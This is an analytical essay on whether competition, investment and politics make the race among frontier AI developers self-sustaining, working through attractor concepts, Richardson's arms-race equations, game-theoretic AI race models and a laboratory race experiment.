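# Is the race to build advanced AI self-sustaining? Competition, money and politics as forces that keep developers accelerating

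## What it means to call a race an attractor

An AI race is a contest to build more capable artificial intelligence sooner than one's rivals. The main competitors are frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments also take part, especially those of the United States and China. Companies working on the same technology are racing only if what each gains by going faster depends on how fast the others go.

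Many people think that no developer can leave the race, even one that wants to. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gave the usual reason for doubt, that companies fear losing ground to competitors if they limit their models for safety.

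The pressure supposedly comes from product markets, investors and politics. Customers can switch to whichever model is best, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company's cut in safety work pushes others to match it. Investors add to the pressure. Homeland Security Newswire notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both want a dominant position before share listings that could bring in tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. US President Donald Trump opposes a slowdown because the country might lose its lead over China. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI wins". These forces may also strengthen one another. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, one respondent blamed race dynamics for heavier lobbying against regulation. Another thought that industry could slow the race with "very easy"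 steps, so even people who worry about the race don't all believe that nobody can slow down.

To say that the AI race is self-sustaining is to say, in complex systems terms, that racing is an attractor. This claim is stronger than it sounds and can be false in more than one way.

### States, basins and feedback

The state of a system is the set of numbers that describes it at a given moment, such as the temperature of a room or the pace of each developer in an AI race. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that the system moves towards from nearby starting points and returns to after a small disturbance. The bottom of a bowl is an attractor for a marble. The top of an upturned bowl is not, because a marble balanced there will roll away for good at the slightest touch. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which the system ends up at that attractor.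 For the marble in the bowl, it is everything inside the rim. In an AI race, a disturbance could be an accident, a pledge, a law or a fall in the stock market.

Feedback explains why a system moves as it does. In reinforcing feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the sound grows into a howl. In balancing feedback, a change causes effects that oppose it, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room.

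"Self-reinforcing" and "attractor" are close to opposites, though people often use them as synonyms. Reinforcing feedback drives a system away from its current state without steering it toward any particular one. The howl of audio feedback settles at a steady volume only because the amplifier reaches its limit, which is a balancing effect. Reinforcing feedback also works in both directions. If one company's acceleration makes the next accelerate, the same loop might let the next slow down when the first does. Evidence that AI developers react to each other therefore doesn't by itself show that they will return to racing after a pause.

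### Richardson's arms race

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote down the best-known model of such reactions. Let x and y be the arms of two countries:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which each country's arms grow. The constants k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, a and b measure how strongly the burden of its own arms holds it back, and g and h represent its standing grievance. *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* describes k and l as mutual fear and a and b as "internal brakes". The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* show that the arms settle at one balance point from any start if ab is greater than kl, and move away from it if ab is smaller.

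If two identical countries have a = b = 0.5 and g = h = 1, with time measured in years, each settles at g/a = 2 units of arms when neither reacts to the other (k = l = 0). If k = l = 0.3 instead, each extra unit of arms in one country raises the other's settling level by 0.6 units, which raises the first's by 0.36 units, and so on in smaller and smaller increases. Both countries then settle at g/(a − k) = 5 units. Rivalry more than doubles each country's arms through a reinforcing loop, but the arms still settle at a stable level.

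That level is an attractor in the full sense. If one country cuts its arms from 5 to 2, the other begins to cut too, reaching about 4.3 in a little over two years. Then both climb back towards 5. An observer who stopped watching after two years would have concluded that one country's restraint spreads to the other.

With k = l = 0.6, each unit of arms in one country prompts 1.2 in the other, so each response is larger than the last. Starting from nothing, each side has about 17 units after ten years and 64 after twenty, and the total never levels off. The growth rate, however, falls towards 10 per cent a year. Halving both arsenals in year twenty raises growth from about 12 to 13 per cent, after which it falls towards 10 again. The race therefore has an attractor if the state is the rate of growth, but not if it is the level of arms. This distinction matters because the argument about AI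 concerns pace.

Small changes to the set-up can change the outcome. If a third identical country joins the calm case, with k still at 0.3, each country reacts to two rivals. Their combined pull is 0.6, the same as in the runaway case, so the three countries race where any two of them would have settled. If each country instead reacts only to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, the arms always settle, so wanting not to fall behind is not enough to produce a runaway.

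Richardson's equations can also have a threshold. If k = l = 0.6 as before, but goodwill replaces the grievance (g = h = −1), the balance point is 10 units each. The countries race if both start above it and disarm if both start below it. Richardson believed that Europe had stood just above such a threshold. He added up the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, and estimated that the goodwill between the two alliances would have offset about £195 million a year. They spent £199 million in 1909 and £289 million in 1913. His straight line fits the data impressively, but there are only four points. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reports that most surveys find only limited evidence of stable equations of this type in data on military spending. Some real arms races have also ended. The equations are therefore more useful for working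 out what a claim about a race implies than for forecasting.

### A system with two attractors

Racing might be an attractor without being the only one. The standard illustration is the stag hunt, a game based on a parable by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if enough of them hold their places, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone.

Ten AI developers could face the same kind of choice as the hunters. A developer that goes fast earns 5.5 whatever the others do. A cautious developer, which holds its models back for longer testing, earns 1 for each other developer that is also cautious, because customers then have fewer rushed products to switch to. If all ten are cautious, each earns 9, and any one that switched to going fast would drop to 5.5. If all ten go fast, each earns 5.5, and any one that switched to caution alone would earn nothing. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning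 that no developer gains by changing only its own choice.

Now let the developers revise their choices one at a time. With seven or more cautious, caution spreads to all ten. With five or fewer it collapses. At six, everything depends on who moves next. Each equilibrium is an attractor with its own basin. (The two concepts are still distinct. In a very large crowd, a split at which caution and speed pay exactly the same is a Nash equilibrium, and one change of mind upsets it.)

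People more often model arms races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by going fast whatever the others do. Universal caution is then not an equilibrium, and no temporary agreement can make it one. In the stag hunt, a temporary agreement is enough to produce lasting caution, provided that enough developers join. A unilateral pause, in which one developer halts whether or not its rivals do, fails in both games, so its failure is little evidence about whether a joint pause would hold. Smith describes a similar argument about weapons by Brito and Intriligator, who held that increasing returns to scale allow several equilibria and that arms control might then shift countries from one with a high level of arms to one with a low level.

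### Incentives and selection

The actors described so far change their behaviour in response to payoffs. A population can also speed up without any member changing its behaviour.

If two companies start at the same size, and one grows by 10 per cent a year and the other by 50, the industry's average growth, weighted by size, is 30 per cent at the start. After five years the slower company makes up about a sixth of the industry and average growth has risen to 43 per cent, even though neither company has changed its habits. This is called selection, which is change in a population because some members shrink as a share of the whole or disappear.

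The two routes often operate together. GreaterWrong, a site that carries material from the forum LessWrong, gives the example of scientists competing for a limited pool of grants. They all spend more time on applications and end up with no more money. Selection removes scientists who opt out, because they soon lose their jobs to those who still compete. If they all promise to limit their hours, each has an incentive to cheat.

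Biologists made a similar distinction when they borrowed the term "arms race". One kind of race is a fox chasing a rabbit, which lasts minutes. The other, as Dawkins and Krebs put it in an article that Smith discusses, is between lineages, and foxes can become faster without any individual fox learning anything. For AI, the difference affects what a remedy has to do. If incentives drive the race, a rule that changes the payoffs should change conduct quickly. If selection drives it, persuading a chief executive to slow down is of little use, because the company would lose ground to its rivals. But selection requires some companies to lose out, and there are few frontier developers, some of which belong to very large firms that can support a slow division for years. I expect incentives to explain more of what happens within any one year, though this is a guess rather than a measurement.

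### The rival explanation

Developers might all be speeding up because computing became cheaper, the methods improved and the products became useful enough to sell. In that case, each developer would accelerate even without rivals.

Richardson's equations show how hard it is to tell whether two countries are reacting to each other. Two countries with k = 0.3 and g = 1 settle at 5. Two countries that ignore each other (k = 0) but have g = 2.5 also settle at 5, and return there after a cut. The two pairs behave differently only when something holds one country down. If one country is kept at 2, the other falls to 3.2 when it reacts to its rival and stays at 5 when it does not. Smith calls this an identification problem, and adds that exponential growth on both sides may come from interest groups at home or from a shared reaction to a third country.

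One of the better attempts to separate the explanations comes from drug research. For *Racing to Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson obtained internal data on individual research programmes from ten large pharmaceutical firms. After they accounted for shocks that hit all the firms together, one firm's research spending was only weakly correlated with another's. A firm also tended to be more productive when its rivals succeeded, which suggests that firms learned from each other's results more than they took prizes from each other. Cockburn and Henderson warn that this does not rule out strategic behaviour, since theory allows strategic rivals to produce almost any pattern. Drug research also differs from AI development, but it had patents and large prizes for coming first, and a simple model of firms reacting to their rivals' moves still fitted it poorly.

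The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar case from history in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He argued that nobody "won" electricity, cars or computers in a lasting way, and that all developed countries now have them. He made an exception for technologies with a sharp threshold, such as nuclear weapons. AI would join them if recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build more capable successors, turned a lead of months into one that rivals could never close. His argument addresses what there is to win but does not settle how companies behave, since they may race for a prize that does not exist.

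### Where the vocabulary came from

Alexander had earlier popularised the idea that competition can trap everybody in it. In one example from his essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), rats on a crowded island give up art to look for food, and those that keep making art die out. He compares incentives to the slope of the land, which fixes a river's course before any rain falls. This metaphor resembles a basin of attraction, but the essay defines no state variable and offers no test of whether a system returns to its earlier state after a disturbance. Alexander also names forces that hold such traps back, including spare resources, physical limits and coordination. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replied that he was too pessimistic, and that much of his pessimism depends on assuming people are wholly selfish instead of, say, 95 per cent selfish.

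Daniel Schmachtenberger, who speaks on risks to civilisation, has popularised the word "attractor". *In Search of the Third Attractor*, a two-part series, summarises his view that chaotic breakdown and authoritarian control are the two most likely outcomes of ever more powerful technology, and puts "attractors" in brackets after "outcomes". A likely outcome is an attractor only if the system tends to return to it after being disturbed. A ball thrown off a roof will very likely hit the pavement, whether or not it would return there after a kick. *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis* comes closer to the technical sense by describing basins and valleys and claiming that escaping either disaster leads into the other. Neither account names a measurable quantity, and both use the word as a metaphor.

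Academic work on complexity has been more careful and has mostly studied other questions. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) treat AI systems and their surroundings as complex systems. The feedback loops they describe are mostly technical, such as models training on text from earlier models, and they worry about failures that spread from one network to another. They recommend that regulators act early, adapt as evidence comes in and accept incomplete information where delay could multiply the harm. They mention that economic incentives may lead companies to deploy AI without sufficient safeguards, but they do not model a race between developers or use the word "attractor". Formal models of AI competition exist, including *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), but several key constants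 in the second have no direct empirical estimates yet.

### Four questions for any episode

To get from metaphor to evidence, one can put the same questions to every case in which somebody slowed down or tried to.

1. Did one actor's speed raise the others' gain from speed? If it did not, the actors were moving in parallel and a common cause is the better explanation.
2. Did the pace return after a disturbance? It has to come back towards its earlier value, and the observer has to wait long enough to see it. A return alone does not prove a race, since countries that ignore each other also recover from a cut.
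3. Did those who slowed lose ground? Lost customers, funds, staff or influence would point to selection, or to a threat of it that works as an incentive. A developer that slowed and lost nothing is awkward for the whole claim.
4. What condition, if changed, altered the outcome? A new rule, a new way to check on rivals or a larger number of participants may have moved the system into another basin, or removed the attractor altogether.

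All four require some measure of pace. There are at least three candidates, which can give different results: spending, the time between releases, and the capability of the models. Spending is an input, as Smith points out for armies, and two countries may get very different forces for the same money. A company can shorten the time between releases by shipping smaller improvements. It can also release less and keep training, which is why *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a lag between what a firm has built and what its rivals can see. Capability is closest to what people care about, but measurements of it depend on which tests are used. Executives' stated wishes can't replace any of these measures. In November 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* reported a finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly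 as the year before, while Amodei was calling for a slower pace.

India and Pakistan long looked like a textbook case of Richardson's process. From 1962 to 1997, their military spending in constant dollars seemed to follow a stable pattern of action and reaction. According to Smith, the pattern appears to have broken down after 1997, at about the time both became nuclear powers. Smith also says that estimates of this kind shift with the measure of spending the researcher picks, so the choice of measure can change the conclusion.

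## Models of an AI race: when speed beats caution

A formal model defines exactly what each actor gains by going faster, which data on military spending do not show. It can therefore be used to work out which assumptions make actors converge on racing and which leave room for caution.

### What a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models AI development as a single contest with one winner. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

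A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by choosing a level just below s − D. Its payoff is then about s − D, its own chance of avoiding disaster. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The follower prefers to undercut the leader when

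s − D > s(1 − e), that is, when s > D/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most D/e without being undercut. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), this limit is 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With e = 0.5, the limit is 0.4. At that safety level, the follower would get 0.2 either by undercutting (0.4 − 0.2) or by giving way (0.4 × 0.5), so it has no reason to undercut. The paper gives the same formula for any number of teams, with D as the gap between the best two.

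Teams could arrive at this result through a series of small cuts to safety. If the leader starts at a safety level of 0.5 with e = 1, the follower cuts its own to just below 0.3 to get ahead, the leader trims its precautions to retake the lead, and so on until the leader is at 0.2 and the follower has nothing left to cut. A leader that later became more careful would lose its place and the cutting would start again, so low safety is an attractor. Safety ends up low here only because the lead is small compared with the enmity. If e were 0.2, the same leader could be completely safe and the follower would let it win.

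The paper's best-known result is that more information about capability can increase the risk of disaster. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and a high µ means that skill counts for more than cutting corners. For two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, there is no risk if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if everyone knows every team's capability, because teams that can see that the race is close have a reason to take chances. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, however, the risk is higher when each team knows only its own capability (56 per cent) than when everyone knows everything (42 per cent). These results are not an argument against inspecting a rival's precautions, because the only information in the model is about capability.

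More teams usually mean more danger. With µ = 2 and an enmity (e) of 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60 per cent when no team knows any team's capability, and to about 67 per cent in the other two cases. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Extra teams then make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. This exception matters little in practice, because at an enmity of 0.5, five teams become safer than two only once the risk has fallen to about 5 per cent.

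### When recklessness spreads by imitation

In Armstrong's model, teams calculate their best move for a race that happens once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead simulates a population of 100 developers that copy whoever is doing well. They meet in pairs and race over W rounds. A SAFE developer pays a cost in every round and moves at speed 1. An UNSAFE developer avoids that cost and moves at a speed s greater than 1, but loses all its earnings with probability p. The first to finish takes a large prize, and developers that finish together share it. Each round also brings in a little income, but an UNSAFE developer has some chance each round of being caught and earning nothing.

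When the race is short, the prize outweighs everything else. In units of the prize per round of work, two SAFE developers earn 1/2 each. Two UNSAFE ones earn (1 − p)s/2 each. When the two types meet, the UNSAFE developer earns (1 − p)s and the SAFE one nothing. Two conditions follow:

- Everyone does better if all are SAFE than if all are UNSAFE when p > 1 − 1/s.
- SAFE does better than UNSAFE in an evenly mixed population, and imitation therefore favours it, when p > 1 − 1/(3s).

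For s = 1.5, the thresholds for p are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where UNSAFE spreads even though all the developers would be better off without it. In their simulations, UNSAFE took over at p = 0.6, inside this zone, and nearly disappeared at p = 0.9, above it.

A third threshold in the payoffs matters more for identifying attractors. If everyone is SAFE, a single developer gains by switching to UNSAFE unless the risk p exceeds 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67 at this speed. Universal caution can therefore survive a small disturbance only if p is above this threshold. Universal recklessness survives such a disturbance at all levels of risk short of near-certain disaster, because a lone SAFE developer never wins the prize.

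| Chance of disaster at speed 1.5 | Better for the developers as a group | What survives a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | UNSAFE | Only UNSAFE |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | SAFE | Only UNSAFE |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | SAFE | Both, but UNSAFE has the larger basin |
| Above 0.78 | SAFE | Both, but SAFE has the larger basin |

The second row is a prisoner's dilemma, and the last two are stag hunts. At p = 0.7, caution spreads only if about 82 per cent of developers are already cautious, while at p = 0.9 the threshold is about 18 per cent. The simulated developers sometimes make mistakes or experiment, which can shift the population from speed to caution or back. As a result, most developers choose speed most of the time at p = 0.7 and caution most of the time at p = 0.9.

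These levels of risk are extremely high, since a company would have to expect to lose everything two times out of three before caution could hold. The speed advantage explains little of this, because the threshold would still be 0.55 if UNSAFE developers were only 10 per cent faster. The result comes mainly from the rule that whoever finishes slightly ahead takes the whole prize. In a market where the second-best product still sells, caution would hold at lower levels of risk.

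Retaliation doesn't help much either. Han and colleagues included a type of developer that starts out SAFE and then copies its opponent's last move, a strategy that often sustains cooperation in repeated games. In a short race, including this type did not change the thresholds. By the time such a developer reacts, its opponent is already ahead, and there is no later round in which to make up for a lost prize.

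The length of the race affects the outcome more than retaliation does. When the race took a million rounds instead of a hundred, the prize came to almost nothing per round, steady income counted for more, and cautious developers took over at the same p = 0.6 at which they had lost the short race. In some long races, developers were more cautious than was good for their own earnings, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking in those cases. That suggestion needs care because they measure welfare by the developers' average earnings. Their results held when disasters also hurt the other racers, but they did not count harm to people outside the race.

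The models described so far assume that every developer can meet and copy every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers on networks instead. On a square grid, where each developer deals with four neighbours, the results hardly changed. In scale-free networks, where a few developers have very many links and most have few, unsafe conduct became much rarer at almost all combinations of speed and risk. It became rarer still when a developer's neighbours also tended to deal with each other. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that influencing a well-chosen minority could be enough to change how the whole population behaves.

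The modelled populations had between 100 and about 1,000 members, which reasonably represents all the firms that sell AI products. But there are only a few frontier developers, and each watches all the others. The fully connected model is more realistic for them, and it lacks the unequal connections that could help.

### More competitors, more danger?

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a contest in which one participant's recklessness can kill everyone. It opens with the worry of some Manhattan Project physicists in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In the model, each player chooses a level of recklessness, x. A higher x makes the player's technology stronger, but at some unknown level the technology destroys all the players. Each player gets −1 in a catastrophe, 0 for losing the contest and π for winning it. A player's chance of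 winning is its x^α divided by the sum of all players' x^α, so when α is large, even a small advantage is almost decisive.

In this model, the most reckless player alone determines the risk. Any more cautious player can gain by taking less care, without adding to the danger, so all players end up equally reckless. If one then becomes more careful, it soon returns to the common level. If one becomes more reckless, the others follow, and only a joint agreement can bring the level back down. Such an agreement can last unless it sets the level so low that the player that values winning most would break it. Above that limit, the players stay at whatever level they jointly move to, so strictly speaking no level in this range is an attractor.

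In Polborn's model, the lowest sustainable risk of catastrophe falls as more players join. With π = 0.1 and α = 3, his formula puts it at 6.7 per cent for two players and 4.5 per cent for five. With α = 30, the figures are 42 and 32 per cent. However, the formula only rules out small increases in recklessness. With α = 30, a player in a five-player race would gain by becoming 5 per cent more reckless than the rest. Allowing for such larger increases raises the five-player figure from 32 to about 38 per cent, so the risk still falls as players join, but by less. Polborn explains that a player's own death is equally bad for it however many others die too, while a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide who wins when there are more players.

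*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, even though Polborn worked on both models. In this model, firms compete to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives.

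The later model gives firms a budget, whereas restraint uses up no resources in the earlier one. That difference probably matters less than whose recklessness can cause the catastrophe, since Armstrong's teams have no budget and adding more of them still usually increases the danger. In a race to be first, a firm's poor safety does damage only if that firm wins, which becomes less likely as rivals multiply. Each firm therefore has less reason to spend on safety. In Polborn's earlier model, a reckless player endangers everybody, itself included, whether or not it wins.

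One can test this by changing that single assumption in Polborn's example with α = 3. If only the winner's recklessness determines the risk, the term (N − 1)/N² in his equilibrium condition, where N is the number of players, becomes (N − 1)/N. The term then rises as players join, instead of falling. The risk becomes 12 per cent with two players, 18 per cent with five and 20 per cent with ten.

Which version fits AI depends on the kind of accident one fears. If the danger comes from the first system to surpass human beings, only the front-runner's precautions matter, and more competitors make matters worse. If a careless company in fifth place could also cause the disaster, Polborn's earlier assumption fits better. Even then, his result omits the way separate risks accumulate, because all his players face the same unknown limit and five of them at the same level are no more likely to cross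 it than one. If each of the five ran a separate risk of 4.5 per cent, the chance that at least one would fail would be about 21 per cent.

The 2026 model also has a critical number of firms, above which reaching AGI changes from having a positive expected value for them to a negative one, yet they race anyway. Dziuda explains in an account by the University of Chicago's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a firm that stays out suffers just as much from a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it makes the outcome safer when the number of firms is below the critical number and more dangerous when it is above.

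According to UChicago Harris, a firm that can credibly commit to going slower should see its rivals slow down too. Armstrong's equations contain a similar effect, which the paper does not discuss. If the lead is 0.1 and e = 0.5, the leader ends up with a safety level of 0.2 and a payoff of 0.2. Suppose the leader makes a binding public commitment to complete safety. The follower then wins, and can do so with a safety level of almost 0.9. The chance of disaster falls from 80 to about 10 per cent, and the former leader gets a payoff of about 0.45 despite losing. The commitment has to be binding because a leader that was free to change its mind would be tempted to lower its safety level slightly and win. In Polborn's 2025 model, the same commitment has no effect, because the other players have no reason to follow one that is more careful than they are.

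Competition can even slow developers down. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) studied when firms release products whose safety is uncertain. If the first firm to market gains an advantage, firms release too early, particularly when they rely on similar technology. But a firm can also learn for free from a rival's experience, which gives each a reason to let the other go first. In that case, the faster one firm moves, the less its rival gains by moving fast, which is the reverse of a race. Both incentives can be present in the same industry, and a model that includes only the first-mover advantage will always predict acceleration.

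### Is the prize worth having?

Most of these models assume that winning is good for the winner. Katja Grace, who writes for the research blog AI Impacts, disputes this in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). She argues that people may race even when the situation does not reward racing. Cities might compete to drag the largest wooden horse through their own gates without knowing whether it contains treasure or enemy soldiers, and seeing other cities pull hard would not help them find out. Her objection matters because people use the supposed logic of the race to justify imposing serious risks on others and to dismiss coordination as hopeless.

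*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar case more fully. It presents its opponents' view as a prisoner's dilemma and then disputes the payoffs, arguing that racing sacrifices safety, that the benefits of winning may be smaller than people think, and that one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race too. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on LessWrong, invites readers to enter their own estimates of the chance of doom and see what those estimates imply.

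*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that a high chance of disaster does not by itself prove Grace right. If a catastrophe would hit both actors no matter who caused it, each expects the same harm from it whether it races or holds back, so the harm cancels out of the comparison. The actors then race however terrible the catastrophe would be.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that quitting does not reduce the danger. Suppose that two developers have equal chances of winning a prize worth 10, and that the chance of disaster is 30 per cent if both race. Taking part is worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 in expected prize money. If the danger stays at 30 per cent when one developer quits, racing is the better choice whatever a disaster would cost. If quitting would reduce the danger to 20 per cent, because the remaining developer could take its time, quitting becomes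 better once a disaster costs more than 35, or three and a half times the prize. An executive who believes that the disaster would kill him could easily put its cost that high. Whether one developer's exit would reduce the danger that much is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a market with two serious competitors and one with six.

Like Scott Alexander's doubts about lasting winners, Grace's argument leaves open how developers will behave, since they act on the payoffs they believe in. An equilibrium of mistaken beliefs can be as stable as one of correct beliefs if nothing corrects them, and in a race towards a technology that does not exist yet, the correction may come too late. Polborn's model strengthens this reply, because the common level of recklessness depends only on the player that values victory most. A single firm convinced of the prize is enough to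 keep all the others at its level, even if they are persuaded that the prize would harm whoever wins it.

The two kinds of race nevertheless respond differently to evidence. In a true prisoner's dilemma, better information about the payoffs changes nothing, because each side already knows that both would be better off if both held back. Developers who race because they overrate the prize or underrate the danger could slow down without a treaty if something changed their minds, such as a serious accident at one of their own companies.

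## A race played in the laboratory

The formal models assume that developers react to a rival's speed in particular ways, and an experiment can test whether people do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of strangers played a short technology race online for money. The game follows the model by Han and colleagues, with people in place of simulated developers.

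### The rules

Each player ran an imaginary company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between SAFE development, which moved them forward 1 step, and UNSAFE development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice and position. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, which made its expected length nine rounds.

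In each round, players earned 1 unit each if both chose SAFE and 2 units each if both chose UNSAFE. If they chose differently, the UNSAFE player earned 2.4 units and the SAFE player 0.6. The prize for finishing ahead was 100 units, which players would split if they tied. Each unit was worth 2 pence, so the full prize was £2.

Choosing UNSAFE also raised the player's risk of a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. This risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a 60 per cent maximum, someone who chose UNSAFE in six rounds out of nine ended with a 40 per cent risk. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback.

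The main analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their average age was 28.5, and 44 per cent were South African. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their choices.

The table shows what players could expect to earn over nine rounds if they never changed their choice, and what participants chose from the second round onwards.

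| Maximum risk | Each of two SAFE players | Each of two UNSAFE players | UNSAFE player facing a SAFE one | SAFE player facing an UNSAFE one | Share of UNSAFE choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56.4% |

With a 90 per cent maximum, two players who always chose SAFE could expect to earn about £1.18 each, and two who always chose UNSAFE about 14 pence. Participants still chose UNSAFE more than half the time. With a 10 per cent maximum, always choosing UNSAFE beat always choosing SAFE whatever the opponent did, yet participants chose SAFE more than a third of the time. Many participants were evidently not working out the best strategy.

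### Risk explained little

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that the 90 per cent group would play more safely than the 60 per cent group, but it did not. They added the 10 per cent group after noticing that many people opened with UNSAFE and then reacted to their opponent. This group chose UNSAFE more often than the others, but the difference was only just statistically significant.

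The three groups also played on different dates and differed in make-up, which further weakens the comparison. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group and 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. Nationality did not predict choices in the analysis, so this imbalance may not matter, but a single round of random assignment would have been more convincing.

Personal attitudes to risk explained even less. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose UNSAFE in the race.

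### Players answered each other

The opponent's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. When the opponent had just chosen UNSAFE, the odds that the player would do so too were about 2.3 times higher, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. Players were also more likely to switch to SAFE when their opponent had just chosen it. Richardson's equations contain the same reinforcing loop.

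First moves mattered less. The odds of choosing UNSAFE later were about a third higher for players who opened with it, but this link became weaker and statistically doubtful once the analysis included the most recent moves.

The paper's title refers to being behind, but the evidence that this affects players' choices is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the opponent's last move. When both players had just chosen SAFE, the one further ahead was less likely to switch to UNSAFE. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis included first-round choices, and not significant (p = 0.113) when it left them out. For players whose own last move was UNSAFE, the estimates add up to a small effect in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data after their original predictions had failed, and a borderline result found this way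 could easily be chance.

Even the reaction to opponents is less certain than it first looks. The preregistered statistical model accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race. In that model, the estimated effect of the opponent's last move was less than half as large as in the comparable later analysis, and it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Players who had just chosen UNSAFE were also less likely to choose it again, so there is little sign that recklessness became a personal habit. Any momentum in these races came mostly from the two players responding to each other.

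The experiment supports the formal models' account of that exchange, which also drives safety down in Armstrong's model. It offers much less evidence about where such exchanges end, which the models also predict. Nothing from outside disturbed the players, so the experiment could not show whether they would return to their earlier behaviour after a disturbance. A simple test would be to make both players choose SAFE for three rounds and then let them choose freely again.

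The experiment also had no comparison group that played without a rival. UNSAFE paid more than SAFE in every round, whatever the opponent did, and some people may have chosen it for that reason alone. The shares of UNSAFE choices therefore don't measure how much competition adds.

### One stable outcome or several?

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an imitation model like that of Han and colleagues, with four strategies:

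- Always Safe chooses SAFE in every round.
- Always Unsafe chooses UNSAFE in every round.
- Conditionally Safe starts with SAFE and then copies the opponent's last move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe starts with UNSAFE and then copies the opponent's last move.

If players can use only the two unconditional strategies, universal UNSAFE play is the only stable outcome when the maximum risk is below 51.5 per cent, and universal SAFE play is the only one when it is above 92.1 per cent. Between these limits both are stable, as in the stag hunt. The payoffs in the table imply that SAFE then spreads only if the share of players already using it exceeds a threshold, which is about 68 per cent when the maximum risk is 60 per cent and about 3 per cent when it is 90 per cent.

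With the two conditional strategies added, each of the three treatments has only one stable outcome, whatever the starting point. Always Safe is no longer stable in any of them, because an opponent can choose UNSAFE once, play SAFE from then on, and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a 90 per cent maximum risk, that one move carries a 10 per cent risk of a setback and raises expected earnings from 59 units to about 99. When the maximum is 10 or 60 per cent, the stable outcome is for both players to choose UNSAFE from the start. When it is 90 per cent, the stable outcome is for everybody to be Conditionally Safe, which means nobody chooses UNSAFE.

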